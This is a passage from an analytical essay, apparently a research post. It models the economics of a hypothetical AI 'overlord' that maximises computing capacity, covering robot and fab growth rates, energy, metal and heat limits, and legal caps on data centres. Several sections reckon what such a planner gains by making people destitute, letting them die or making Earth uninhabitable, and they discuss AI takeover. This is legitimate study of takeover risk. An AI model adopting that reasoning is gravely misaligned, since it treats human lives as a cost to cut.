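In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras they wear and advising them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, management three times as effective and twice as many people in manual jobs. People are very useful to the planner at this stage because nothing else can do the physical work yet.

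Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots. The note estimates the speed by comparing the $2.6 trillion of value that American manufacturing produced in 2022 with the $5.4 trillion of physical capital it used. This suggests that the capital could double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten the estimate to a year or less, because factories could run day and night and AI might manage them two to four times better.

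They also estimated the payback time from the price of a robot. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months, but they lengthen this to between one and two years because someone has to build new factories for all the robots. Cheap AI engineers and managers then shorten it to about a year. They put less weight on this method, which is reasonable because the adjustments are larger than the original five-month estimate.

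The agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two analyses were fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of output and capital, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Davidson and Hadshar's note also isn't quite consistent, since its main text suggests about a year for the first doublings and its appendix ends with "a few years".

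The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Forethought expects doubling times to shrink to weeks or days by then, based on an analogy with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But rats eat food that other organisms have made, while an industrial economy also has to smelt copper and etch chips. The analogy shows that it is physically possible for something complicated to copy itself quickly, but gives little idea of whether an industrial economy could.

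The note uses learning curves, which track how costs fall as production grows, to support the analogy. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled between one and five times. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to a billionfold increase in the number of robots. By the end of that increase, the number of robots would double in a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the aggressive one. The last result clearly extrapolates far beyond the data. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The one-year figure for early robot factories rests partly on data, but the estimates for later stages are conjecture.

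### The dispute over explosive growth

Most economists do not expect such rapid growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, one side points out that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through electrification, industrial chemistry and the computer. The other side answers that AI could substitute for human labour. That reply seems right, because electric motors and computers still needed people to run them, and the number of people grew slowly.

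Forecasts for AI are low too. Binder cites a well-known analysis by a Nobel laureate which estimates that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, and objects that it largely freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. Such forecasts cover tools that help workers with some of their tasks, while Binder asks what happens once there are no workers. He admits that the economists may be right, but says their forecast then amounts to a prediction that full automation won't happen.

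The two sides measure different things. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, defines explosive growth as world GDP growing by 30% a year. It finds earlier reports on the subject useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because the price of a manufactured good would collapse as machines made more of it. GDP could therefore grow much more slowly than the stock of steel and machinery, and the planner cares about the machinery.

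A more serious objection is that a few tasks might be hard to automate. The economists Jones and Tonetti studied past automation and used their findings to model future growth. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but only very gradually. Output is limited by "weak links", the tasks that people still perform, because faster machines at other tasks can't easily make up for them.

Binder replies that people who lose their other jobs can move to the remaining tasks. If one task in twenty still needs humans, production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers. At his growth rate for today's equipment use, that would take a little over five years (own arithmetic). This assumes that the twenty tasks need similar numbers of people and that displaced workers can learn the last one, so the limit might come earlier. Either way, the objection doesn't apply to Newman's overlord, which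 has full AGI by assumption. If some tasks did still need humans, people would stay valuable, as Smith told Newman.

Others doubt that fast growth would happen even if it were possible. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is correct about the calculations, because the equations for g* leave out the effects of voters, regulators and cautious investors.

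Binder argues separately that the explosion would be hard to prevent. Slow adoption might delay it by a few years, he says, and a ban would have to hold everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. That is plausible, but it is a political argument, and the input-output tables are not evidence for it. For a planner who controls everything, though, only the possible growth rate matters, because a strict maximiser with nobody to persuade would choose the fastest growth possible.

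### What fast growth does to the overlord's sums

The range for g* quantifies Newman's "fairly quickly." If g* is between 0.45 and 0.59 and no bottleneck appears, one unit of capacity grows to between 90 and 365 units in ten years (own arithmetic). The illustrative two-year doubling time gave only 32 units.

But fast growth also raises the cost of replacing people, because the replacement server ties up capital. With a g* of 0.59 and the central estimate of brain compute, replacing a desk worker costs about $2,110 a year (own calculation, with other prices unchanged). This is above the $1,350 poverty line, so the overlord should keep the desk worker.

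Assuming "other prices unchanged" is a problem because houses tie up capital too. Building a new dwelling for just $3,000 would lose the overlord about $1,770 of growth every year (own arithmetic), more than the entire poverty-line budget. Food is less of a problem because people eat it soon after the harvest, although tractors and barns also tie up capital. The overlord gives up far less growth by keeping existing houses, because it can't easily turn them into factories. It might be willing to keep a working adult who already has a home, but refuse to build a new home for anybody.

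## What limits the conversion of energy into compute

These growth rates assume an economy with every input in the right proportion. Newman's fifth premise is that the overlord can achieve this balance, so that no shortage leaves it with land, food and electricity it can't use. Whether a shortage would help people depends on which input is short.

### Short of chips or short of power

Suppose power plants supply 150 gigawatts (GW), of which people use 50. If the overlord has only enough chips to use 100 GW, all its chips are running. Starving everyone would free 50 GW but add no compute, and the overlord would lose whatever people produced. If it has enough chips to use 200 GW, half of them sit idle, and cutting people off raises compute by 50% (own arithmetic with invented numbers). Land works the same way.

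A worker's value also depends on whether chips or energy are scarce. By the central brain estimate, the share of a server that replaces a desk worker draws about 92 watts on average, while a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies about 97 watts (own arithmetic). When chips are scarce, the worker saves hardware and eats energy that has no better use. If only energy is scarce, the worker eats about as much energy as they save, even before counting the energy used for farming and heating.

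The example with too few chips leaves out construction. The overlord could use the spare 50 GW to smelt steel and build chip factories, so a chip shortage protects people only as long as extra energy, land and robots can't end it.

### Rock's law and older fabs

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. It describes the cost of a factory, not the cost of compute. Each generation of fab also makes more powerful chips, and the price of a given amount of computing fell for decades while fabs became more expensive. Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* uses Rock's law as evidence for a lasting chip shortage, reasoning that energy prices have not changed much over time, so something other than energy must be making compute more expensive to build. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* (Teece, 2025) looks at chipmaking through both Rock's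 law and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Under Rock's law, fab prices also rise slowly compared with the growth the overlord expects. The price of a fab doubles every four years, so one that costs $25 billion now would cost $800 billion in twenty years. Capital growing at a g* of 0.59 increases more than tenfold every four years (own arithmetic), so the newest fab would take up a smaller and smaller share of the overlord's resources.

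If it did become unaffordable, the overlord could follow Newman's suggestion and keep building the previous kind. Copying an old design should also save time, because engineers have already learned how to get working chips out of it. But older chips use more electricity for the same computation. Newman's answer to Smith therefore weakens the protection that scarce chips give people and also increases the overlord's competition with them for energy.

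### Why fabs take so long

A better argument for a chip bottleneck is time. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, lists the delays:

- A leading-edge fab takes two to four years to build.
- The most advanced chips need lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, at about $300 million each, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.
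- A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of process steps. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, so engineers have to make real wafers to find out. New leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of this.

The engineer expects AGI to raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to only 17% or 18%, even with humanoid robots. Growth that slow would badly undermine Newman's argument, but the essay calls the figure a guess. The estimate covers only the next two to three years and is mostly about robots working as technicians inside fabs, which already use very little human labour. The overlord's robots would also make the lithography machines, the optics inside them and the tools that make the optics. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop like this, in which robots do everything from mining the raw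 materials to running the chip factories.

A long delay doesn't by itself stop fast growth, because the overlord can order more fabs in advance. If a fab takes three years to build and the economy grows at a rate of 0.59 per year, the overlord has to start almost six times as many fabs as it would if they appeared instantly. Data centres make up about 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so multiplying their entire cost by six would raise their share to only about 3% (own arithmetic).

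Binder gave much the same answer in 2026, when a reader of the first part of his series suggested that chip production might be the main bottleneck. Posting as djbinder, he replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that producing more can make up for longer lead times. The reader also expected a fairly fast explosion overall but wasn't convinced, and said that everything depends on whether huge spending can rapidly expand a very complex industry, and that the shortage might arrive after the fourth doubling instead of the first.

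Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his model's larger sectors. He said that if AGI needed a thousand times more compute than a brain, the cost could slow growth a lot, but he expected the problem to be temporary.

I think Binder is right about an economy that is already growing steadily. The reader's objection is strongest when that growth is just starting, since ordering six times as many fabs achieves nothing if suppliers can't make the machines to fill them. The chip industry already has trouble keeping up with far slower growth. In an undated survey by IBM and the industry association SEMI, 83% of chip buyers reported supply problems. Another reader of Binder's series pointed to memory chips as an example of such a shortage.

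### Why AGI might be expensive and then cheap

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) asks what would happen to the price of the chips, electricity and robots that make up an AGI. Economists have two well-supported principles that give opposite answers. One is that when a population grows, people find useful work for the newcomers, so labour stays valuable. By that reasoning, AGI should stay expensive however much of it there is. The other is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, companies build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply, which implies that AGI should become cheap.

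Byrnes answers that the price of AGI at any moment depends on whether supply or demand is growing faster. If demand for socks suddenly quadrupled, socks would be expensive until manufacturers built more factories, and then the price would return to about normal. AGI has no normal price to return to, because cheap AGI finds new things to do and so creates more demand for AGI. Byrnes concludes that anyone who accepts both principles should expect the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year. That follows only if factories can expand quickly, which the Samsung engineer doubts.

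In the short run the stock of chips is fixed, so compute is worth whatever its best use is worth, and a person who does $70,000 of desk work a year saves compute worth up to that much. In the long run the overlord can build another server, so the worker saves only what that server costs. At a g* of 0.59, that cost was about $2,110 a year. Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour, or less than $200 for a working year of 2,000 hours (own arithmetic), which is too little for anyone to live on.

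The survival of the overlord's workers therefore depends on how long the short run lasts. The world's computers in 2023 could replace about 4.4 million workers, and the stock would have to grow roughly a thousandfold to replace everyone who works today. That would take ten years if the stock doubled every year, or about 41 years if it grew by 18% a year, as in the Samsung engineer's optimistic case (own arithmetic, ignoring improvements in the chips themselves). Scarce compute might therefore protect a worker for a whole career or only part of one.

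### Energy that pays for itself

Energy has the slowest payback of all the industries in Binder's data. In the fourth part of his series, he calculates each industry's payback time, measured in that industry's own product. Machine tools take about 29 days, oil and gas about 41 days, and electricity from large solar farms 1.6 years. Computing takes only ten days because making more computing uses little computing, but this figure doesn't measure how long it takes to build a fab.

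This slow payback limits the whole economy. Binder finds a g* of 1.15 with today's fuels, if factories run around the clock and leave out what human workers need. In an all-electric economy powered by today's solar panels, g* falls to 0.48. Free energy would raise it only to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools would then be the limit.

Solar panels take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years, far longer than a fast-growing economy needs. To estimate how much shorter this time could be, Binder multiplies the mass of material in each part by the energy needed to make a kilogram of that material. Chemistry sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram. For example, separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes a certain amount of energy however good the factory is. The best iron and aluminium plants already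 use only about twice the minimum, so most of the improvement has to come from using less material.

His panel is a plastic film that rolls out over the ground like the sheeting farmers use to cover soil. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. Each square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts in a sunny place, so it generates as much energy as it took to make in about 1.2 days (own arithmetic).

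Including batteries for the night, voltage converters and 1,000 kilometres of power line raises the energy payback time to about ten days. The smelters and factories that make this equipment also take energy to build. After including them and the construction delays, Binder finds that the whole system could double in about 16 days.

He developed this design with the help of an AI model, and it exists only on paper. Nobody yet makes its solar cells at commercial scale, and a catalyst in its batteries has lasted only a few hundred hours in tests. But even if the estimate were ten times too optimistic, the system would double in 160 days, about as fast as Binder's economy could grow with free energy (own arithmetic). Energy capacity would then no longer grow much more slowly than steel and machine tools.

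In principle, a nuclear reactor could also return the energy used to build it within days or weeks of starting, but reactors are large and take years to build. If the overlord spends that energy an average of five years before the reactor starts, at a g* of 0.59 the same energy invested elsewhere would have grown 19-fold by then (own arithmetic). Binder favours solar for this reason.

None of this helps much in the first few years, when the overlord has to start from existing power plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover from today's American economy and finds that machinery and metals double within months, while electricity grows the slowest of the key industries. Its first doubling takes 4.3 years if equipment runs as much as it does today and 2.4 years if equipment runs around the clock. Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4 years to about four. The American power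 industry also has little recent experience of expanding. Decades of near-zero growth in demand have shaped its regulations and commercial habits, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Chips, power or both could therefore be scarce in the early years. People would be in most danger if chip production grew faster than electricity supply, because the power they use could then run idle chips.

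### Metals, oil and coal

Newman's overlord would also need a lot of metal. For most of it, Binder expects higher costs, not a hard limit. Iron and aluminium ores are plentiful. Copper is the most worrying metal because miners have already used much of the best ore. If ore contains half as much copper, they have to dig up and crush twice as much rock, so Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne rises in proportion:

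| Size of economy | Copper in the ore | Mining equipment per tonne of copper | Years to get there at g* = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 | 3.9 |

When rock contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. By my own arithmetic, an overlord would be close to that point within about four years if its whole economy grew at the maximum rate from the start. It could replace most copper wiring with aluminium, which is bulkier but only half as heavy for the same current. Mining is also a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took two to three times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02.

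The thin solar panels would also run short of materials. At 100 terawatts, they would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Iodine is available from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks other designs could do without caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts.

Oil is a tighter limit. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Doubling the world's capital would take between 700 and 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal for much longer. According to Binder, an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

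His main reason for giving up coal is the climate. The overlord would care about climate damage only where it reduced output. If it had already decided not to feed anybody, failed harvests would not matter to it. It might therefore burn coal and grow at about 1.15 a year, while a planner who needed a liveable climate and had only today's solar panels would grow at 0.48. Keeping people alive could then slow growth far more than providing their food and housing would. Better solar panels would prevent most of this slowdown, which is one reason the speed of Binder's thin film matters so much.

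### Scarcity by law

Even if compute isn't naturally scarce, a government could make it scarce by limiting the energy data centres use, as Smith and Newman discussed. In the example with idle chips, suppose the law allows data centres no more than 100 GW. Cutting people off would still free 50 GW, but nobody could legally use it to run the chips. The cap applies only to AI, so it is a producer-specific constraint, and comparative advantage works as it would if the idle chips didn't exist.

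A cap on data centres alone would not directly limit steelworks and mines, which also compete with people for land and power and make up far more of Binder's fastest-growing economy. It would restrain them indirectly, because the robots that run them need compute. But as chips improved, data centres could direct more robots with the same electricity. Over time, the government would have to tighten the cap or extend it to the rest of industry.

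How much a broader cap slows growth depends on how the law defines it. In the economy with only machines and energy, which doubled in about nine months, reserving a fifth of all energy for people lowers g* from 0.91 to 0.74, and the economy doubles in about eleven months. The energy people receive then grows at the same rate as the economy. If the law instead freezes the energy that workshops may use at its starting level, they can never build more than ten machines a year. An economy that starts with eleven machines then has 111 after ten years, compared with about 98,000 without the freeze (own arithmetic).

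In his 2026 preface to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith leaned towards a mild version of the law, one that might stop short of the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders was advocating.

The United States has no hard cap on the energy that computing uses and no mandatory efficiency standards for AI training, according to an undated opinion article in Scientific American criticising their absence. The article also describes emergency procedures that grid operators have begun using to curtail power use, but these protect the grid in a crisis and don't reserve a share for households. Binder mentions that the American government also temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, days after its release in 2026, but these didn't limit the energy or land that data centres could use.

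A cap would also have to hold everywhere, which is the difficulty Binder sees in a ban on robots. He argues that even if the United States and China both agreed to hold back, they would still have to stop every other country from building the robots, and the temptation would never go away.

The strength of this argument depends on how strict the cap is. In the economy with only machines and energy, a country that reserves a fifth of its energy for people takes about four years to fall to half the size of an unrestricted rival, while one that freezes industrial energy use takes less than two (own arithmetic). A mild cap would give governments more time to negotiate, but it would not remove the incentive to cheat.

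Governments that did reach an agreement might find chips easier to police than electricity. Power plants are widespread, while a single company makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. While that remains true, governments could enforce a cap by controlling who gets the machines. A country outside the agreement could still make older kinds of chips without those machines, if it had enough electricity to run the chips.

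## What keeping humans alive costs the build-out

Newman's third premise is that the planner can convert the resources that sustain humans into computing capacity. Suppose for now that it faces no bottlenecks or legal barriers, so that a dollar's worth of food becomes a dollar's worth of machinery. Its capacity would then grow faster without people, and a short calculation shows how much faster.

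### A growth model with people in it

Without people, capital grows at the maximum rate g*. With people, the planner first has to set aside C, the yearly cost of sustaining them:

K′ = g*·K − C

Here K′ is the yearly change in K. The model leaves out the value of human work, which would make people cheaper to keep. If the planner starts with capital K₀ and C stays constant, capital after t years is

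K(t) = K₀·[φ + (1 − φ)·e^(g*t)], where φ = C/(g*·K₀)

The fraction φ is the share of the economy's initial growth that people use up. After a few years the exponential term dwarfs everything else, so capital is lower than it would have been without people by the fraction φ. It therefore reaches any given size later, by −ln(1 − φ)/g* years. With g* = 0.7 the delays look like this (own arithmetic):

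| φ | Capital after ten years, from a start of 1 | Delay | Delay if the economy is already 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | none | none |
| 0.1 | 987 | 55 days | half a day |
| 0.5 | 549 | 1 year | 2.6 days |
| 0.8 | 220 | 2.3 years | 4.2 days |

The row for φ = 0.8 is closest to the present, since people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If φ reached 1, people would consume the whole surplus and the economy would never grow.

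Nearly all of the delay comes from spending in the first few years, when the economy is small and about to multiply. After ten years the economy is hundreds of times larger, so the same food takes a much smaller share of its resources. At g* = 0.7, half of the total loss comes from the first year's spending and 97% from the first five years' (own arithmetic). The last column of the table shows the same effect. If the overlord supported everyone until the economy was 100 times larger, it would gain a few days at most by stopping then.

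Fast growth also shortens the delay that keeping people alive causes. If φ starts at 0.5 and people's resource needs stay fixed, doubling g* to 1.4 cuts the delay from a year to 75 days. Halving g* to 0.35 raises φ to 1, and the build-out never starts (own arithmetic). This is consistent with the earlier finding that high growth makes a new house very expensive for the overlord. A dollar spent on housing forgoes more future capital when growth is fast, but the economy also needs less time to make up the loss.

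### A smaller economy or a later one

A planner could describe the same loss as half of all future capital or as one year. Whether growth ever ends determines which description matters.

If growth continues forever, the planner with φ = 0.5 has half as much capital at every later date, and the absolute gap keeps widening. Newman's reasoning about compounding then applies in full.

Suppose a physical limit stops growth at 1,000 times today's capital. The economy reaches that limit in 9.9 years without people and in 10.9 years with them. Both economies are then the same size, and the one-year delay becomes a smaller part of their history as time passes. Feeding people then takes only 0.05% of what the economy could otherwise invest or use each year (own arithmetic), but over a million years that adds up to far more than the output lost to the late start. A planner with a long horizon should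 therefore care mostly about how high the limit is, because a higher limit makes the same upkeep a smaller share of output.

Competition makes the proportional loss important again, because a delay that hardly matters to a planner who controls everything could decide the outcome between rivals. If two rivals grow at the same rate but one supports people at φ = 0.5, that one will be half the size of the other until one of them reaches a limit. The larger one might use that time to take land or win a war.

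### Starting from today's economy

The model assumes that the planner starts with the right mix of capital. It wouldn't, because the American economy has many restaurants and few machine-tool plants. Binder's model of the changeover accounts for this by covering 71 industries and letting the planner choose where to invest at every moment. In that model, electricity was the slowest key industry to expand.

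He notes that a planner who maximised growth with no other constraint would stop producing essential goods and services. So he adds a constraint. Consumption of every kind of good must stay at least at today's level, and only what is left over can go into growth. Energy output, which he takes as the best single measure of the economy's size, then grows as follows. The last column gives the simple model's times with g* = 0.71, which is Binder's rate for round-the-clock use in this version, and φ = 0.78, chosen to fit (own arithmetic):

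| Energy output | Years, equipment used as today | Years, round the clock | Years, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With one adjustable number, φ, the simple model reproduces all three round-the-clock results, so it describes the path well. A φ of 0.78 means the economy runs about 2.1 years behind one that grows at the maximum rate from the first day. The same calculation for today's use of equipment gives a φ of about 0.89 and a lag of 4.1 years (own arithmetic).

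It would be wrong to blame the whole lag on people. Part of it exists because the economy has too few factories that make machinery, and that would still be true if everyone disappeared. Binder considers this the main obstacle. **None of his runs removes the requirement to maintain consumption, so he never directly measures what the overlord would gain by abandoning people.**

His runs with different saving rates don't measure how much keeping humans alive would slow the build-out, because consumption in them still can't fall below today's level. With equipment running round the clock, energy output doubles in just under six years at a saving rate s of 20%, in 3.8 years at 30% and in 2.6 years at 50%. Saving more than about 70% adds no speed, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. These results show that the planner gains little by denying people a further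 rise in living standards, but they don't show what it would gain by cutting off their food.

Binder also lets the planner scrap existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts, which is similar to Newman's suggestion of turning the materials in houses into robots. America has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy wouldn't need. Scrapping them speeds up the doubling of energy output by a few months at most, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the materials. Binder says this is because most capital is used to make things that people need, and most of the surplus, such as housing, is of little use for building factories. A planner that had abandoned people could ignore the first reason, but houses would still contain few of the parts needed for a steelworks.

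The same difficulty applies to much of what people consume. In a simpler model, Binder has investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. He takes 13% as a rough upper limit for that share, because America already spends that much on physical capital and most other output is consumer goods and services that the robots couldn't use. Total output doubles in about five years if the share is 13%, and in about twelve if it is 0.1%. A build-out could therefore begin with a tiny part of the economy and leave almost everyone's consumption alone, although it would take several years longer.

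Newman's premise thus holds for some of what sustains humans but, at least at first, not for the rest. Electricity, diesel and steel can go straight into the build-out, but a hair salon can't, and the robot that cuts the hair has to move to other work before it adds to growth. Over a few years the difference matters less, because the overlord would stop replacing the salons as they wore out.

### Poverty gets the overlord most of the gain

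Binder's constraint protects the present American standard of living, which costs far more than survival. Americans consume roughly $70,000 of goods and services per person each year, including what the government provides. The poverty line used earlier for a worker's upkeep was $1,350, about 2% of that. If consumption accounted for all of φ's value of 0.78, cutting everyone's consumption to the poverty line would lower φ to about 0.015 and the delay to eight days.

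The world as a whole has less to spare than America. It produces around $25,000 per person at comparable prices, and if people consume four-fifths of this, the poverty line is about 7% of their consumption. If the world economy otherwise behaves like the American one, φ falls to about 0.05 and the delay to four weeks (own arithmetic throughout). These figures assume the overlord can convert everything people give up, so the true gain from abandoning them is probably smaller.

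A planner that wanted to build computing capacity as fast as possible could get nearly all of the extra speed by making people very poor. Letting them die would bring the build-out forward by a further week to a month. A strict maximiser would still let them die if their work was worth less than it takes to keep them at the poverty line. But keeping people alive would delay the build-out much less than keeping them comfortable, which would delay it by only a few years.

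The estimate leaves out what it would take to get rid of people. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that humans would fight back, and that industrial growth is unlikely to kill them incidentally unless they lose all power almost at once. Newman assumes that the overlord can take power from them that quickly, but anyone with less control might lose more than a month to the fighting.

### People compared with the Sun

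Over a longer period, the overlord's limit is energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That figure comes from If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the companion site to a book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Here it is beside some larger flows of energy (shares are own arithmetic):

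| | Watts | Share of the sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human metabolism | 8 × 10^11 | 0.0004% | 2 × 10^−15 |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 0.01% | 5 × 10^−14 |
| Growth of all plants | 10^14 | 0.05% | 2 × 10^−13 |
| Sunlight over farms and pasture | 2 × 10^16 | 9% | 4 × 10^−11 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 100% | 5 × 10^−10 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | | 1 |

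Land is the largest physical requirement for keeping humans alive, because farming is very inefficient. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, roughly 9% of Earth's surface, and the sunlight over them carries more than 20,000 times the 800 gigawatts that people's bodies use.

Even so, taking the farmland would not help the overlord for long. Most sunlight falls on oceans, which are nearly empty, as are deserts and ice caps. An economy that doubles every year and needs ever more area would fill all of these, and the farms would then give it room for another seven weeks of growth. The overlord could also feed people without farms. If a factory could turn electricity into food at 5% efficiency, feeding everyone would take 16 terawatts, a little less than humanity's present energy use (own arithmetic, with an illustrative efficiency).

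The planner could also burn living things for fuel. Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it, though Soares says he is quoting this from memory and hasn't checked it for years. If the figure is right, burning a forest would provide, once, as much energy as perfect solar collectors on the same ground would deliver in about ten days. That might help a little at the very beginning, when the planner had few solar panels.

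In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman says an economy near Earth's limits could capture 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, which would provide about a million watts per person. If computers and robots were as efficient as biology, this would run 50,000 human-equivalent brains or 10,000 human-sized robots for each living human. Each person's body would use one ten-thousandth of that power.

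### Waste heat

Feeding people takes few resources at that scale, but they also need a habitable planet. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Shulman expects this to be what limits industry on Earth. He told 80,000 Hours that fission plants could produce enormous amounts of energy, but that too many of them would eventually boil the oceans.

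Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how quickly a growing civilisation would reach this limit. A planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet that has to shed 1% more heat becomes about 0.25% hotter. For Earth, that is roughly 0.7°C. Human energy use now adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from man-made greenhouse gases. Their formula gives the following results if fossil or nuclear fuel provides the energy and its use grows at 0.7 a year (own arithmetic):

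| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming from waste heat alone | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1°C | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2°C | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11°C | 9.9 |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 80°C | 13.2 |

The formula simplifies by treating the whole planet as a single point. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against detailed climate simulations for America and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54°C in the simulations, so the table may be slightly too optimistic. They conclude that energy use growing at about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. At a continuous growth rate of 0.7 a year, which roughly doubles energy use annually, the same expansion would take 14 years (own arithmetic).

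Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear power does, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A panel adds heat only if it is darker than what it covers. If panels reflect 10% of sunlight, the surface they cover reflects 30%, and the panels turn 20% into electricity, each watt of electricity adds about one watt of heat. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds about three. The planner could therefore make about three times as much electricity from solar for the same warming, which would allow about a year and a half more growth (own arithmetic). Panels would add less heat over dark ocean water and more over bright desert sand.

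### Why a habitable Earth costs more than food

Machines could tolerate a much hotter planet than people can, although chips would be harder to cool. Suppose a planner who protects the climate has to stop at 100 times today's energy use, while one who does not protect it continues to 10,000 times. If industry could never leave Earth, protecting the climate would permanently reduce the planner's final capacity by 99%. Feeding everyone at today's standard of living would take less than 0.01% of the surplus at the higher limit (own arithmetic).

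Giving up coal to protect the climate would slow the build-out at an even earlier stage. At Binder's growth rates, a tenfold expansion takes 4.8 years with today's solar panels and 2.0 years with today's fuels (own arithmetic). The difference of 2.8 years is about as long as the delay from supporting everyone at φ = 0.8, and far longer than the delay from supporting them at the poverty line.

Shulman's answer to the heat limit is to move industry off the planet. The rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy as Earth receives, and room to get rid of heat. There is little need to keep chips on Earth, since computers in orbit could do research and send back the results. Once the overlord can build in space, keeping Earth habitable no longer limits its final size. The overlord loses only the time between reaching the heat limit on Earth and growing at full speed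 in space.

Estimates of how long keeping humans alive would delay the build-out are mostly guesswork. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented under *But why would the AI kill us?* that keeping Earth liveable would slow an AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year". He guessed that killing humans would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thought preserving Earth would mean giving up more, but probably still less than a billionth of all resources.

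Neither of them shows a calculation, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. Their figure for keeping people alive is close to the four weeks estimated above for the poverty line, but the agreement is weak evidence because their figure is a guess. A delay of only a month seems optimistic for sparing the whole planet if the economy doubles once a year, because space factories would have to be nearly ready when industry on Earth reached the heat limit, after perhaps seven years of growth. A month is more plausible with much better technology. If the economy doubled every 16 days, like Binder's hypothetical thin-film solar system, the whole expansion from 100 to 10,000 times today's energy use would take 106 days (own arithmetic), so even an indifferent planner could gain only about 106 days by overheating the planet before it moved into space.

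Greenblatt also points out that the planner could keep people alive without keeping the planet habitable, by moving everyone into shelters and then letting the oceans boil. Suppose a shelter costs $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total. If the planner starts with America's $50 trillion of capital and waits to build the shelters until it has 100 times as much, they delay it by about three months. If it waits until it has 1,000 times as much, the delay is only eight days, but by then waste heat would have warmed the planet by about 11°C if energy use had grown in step with capital (own arithmetic, with an illustrative price). Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the total by Greenblatt's estimate, though many people would not regard that as survival.

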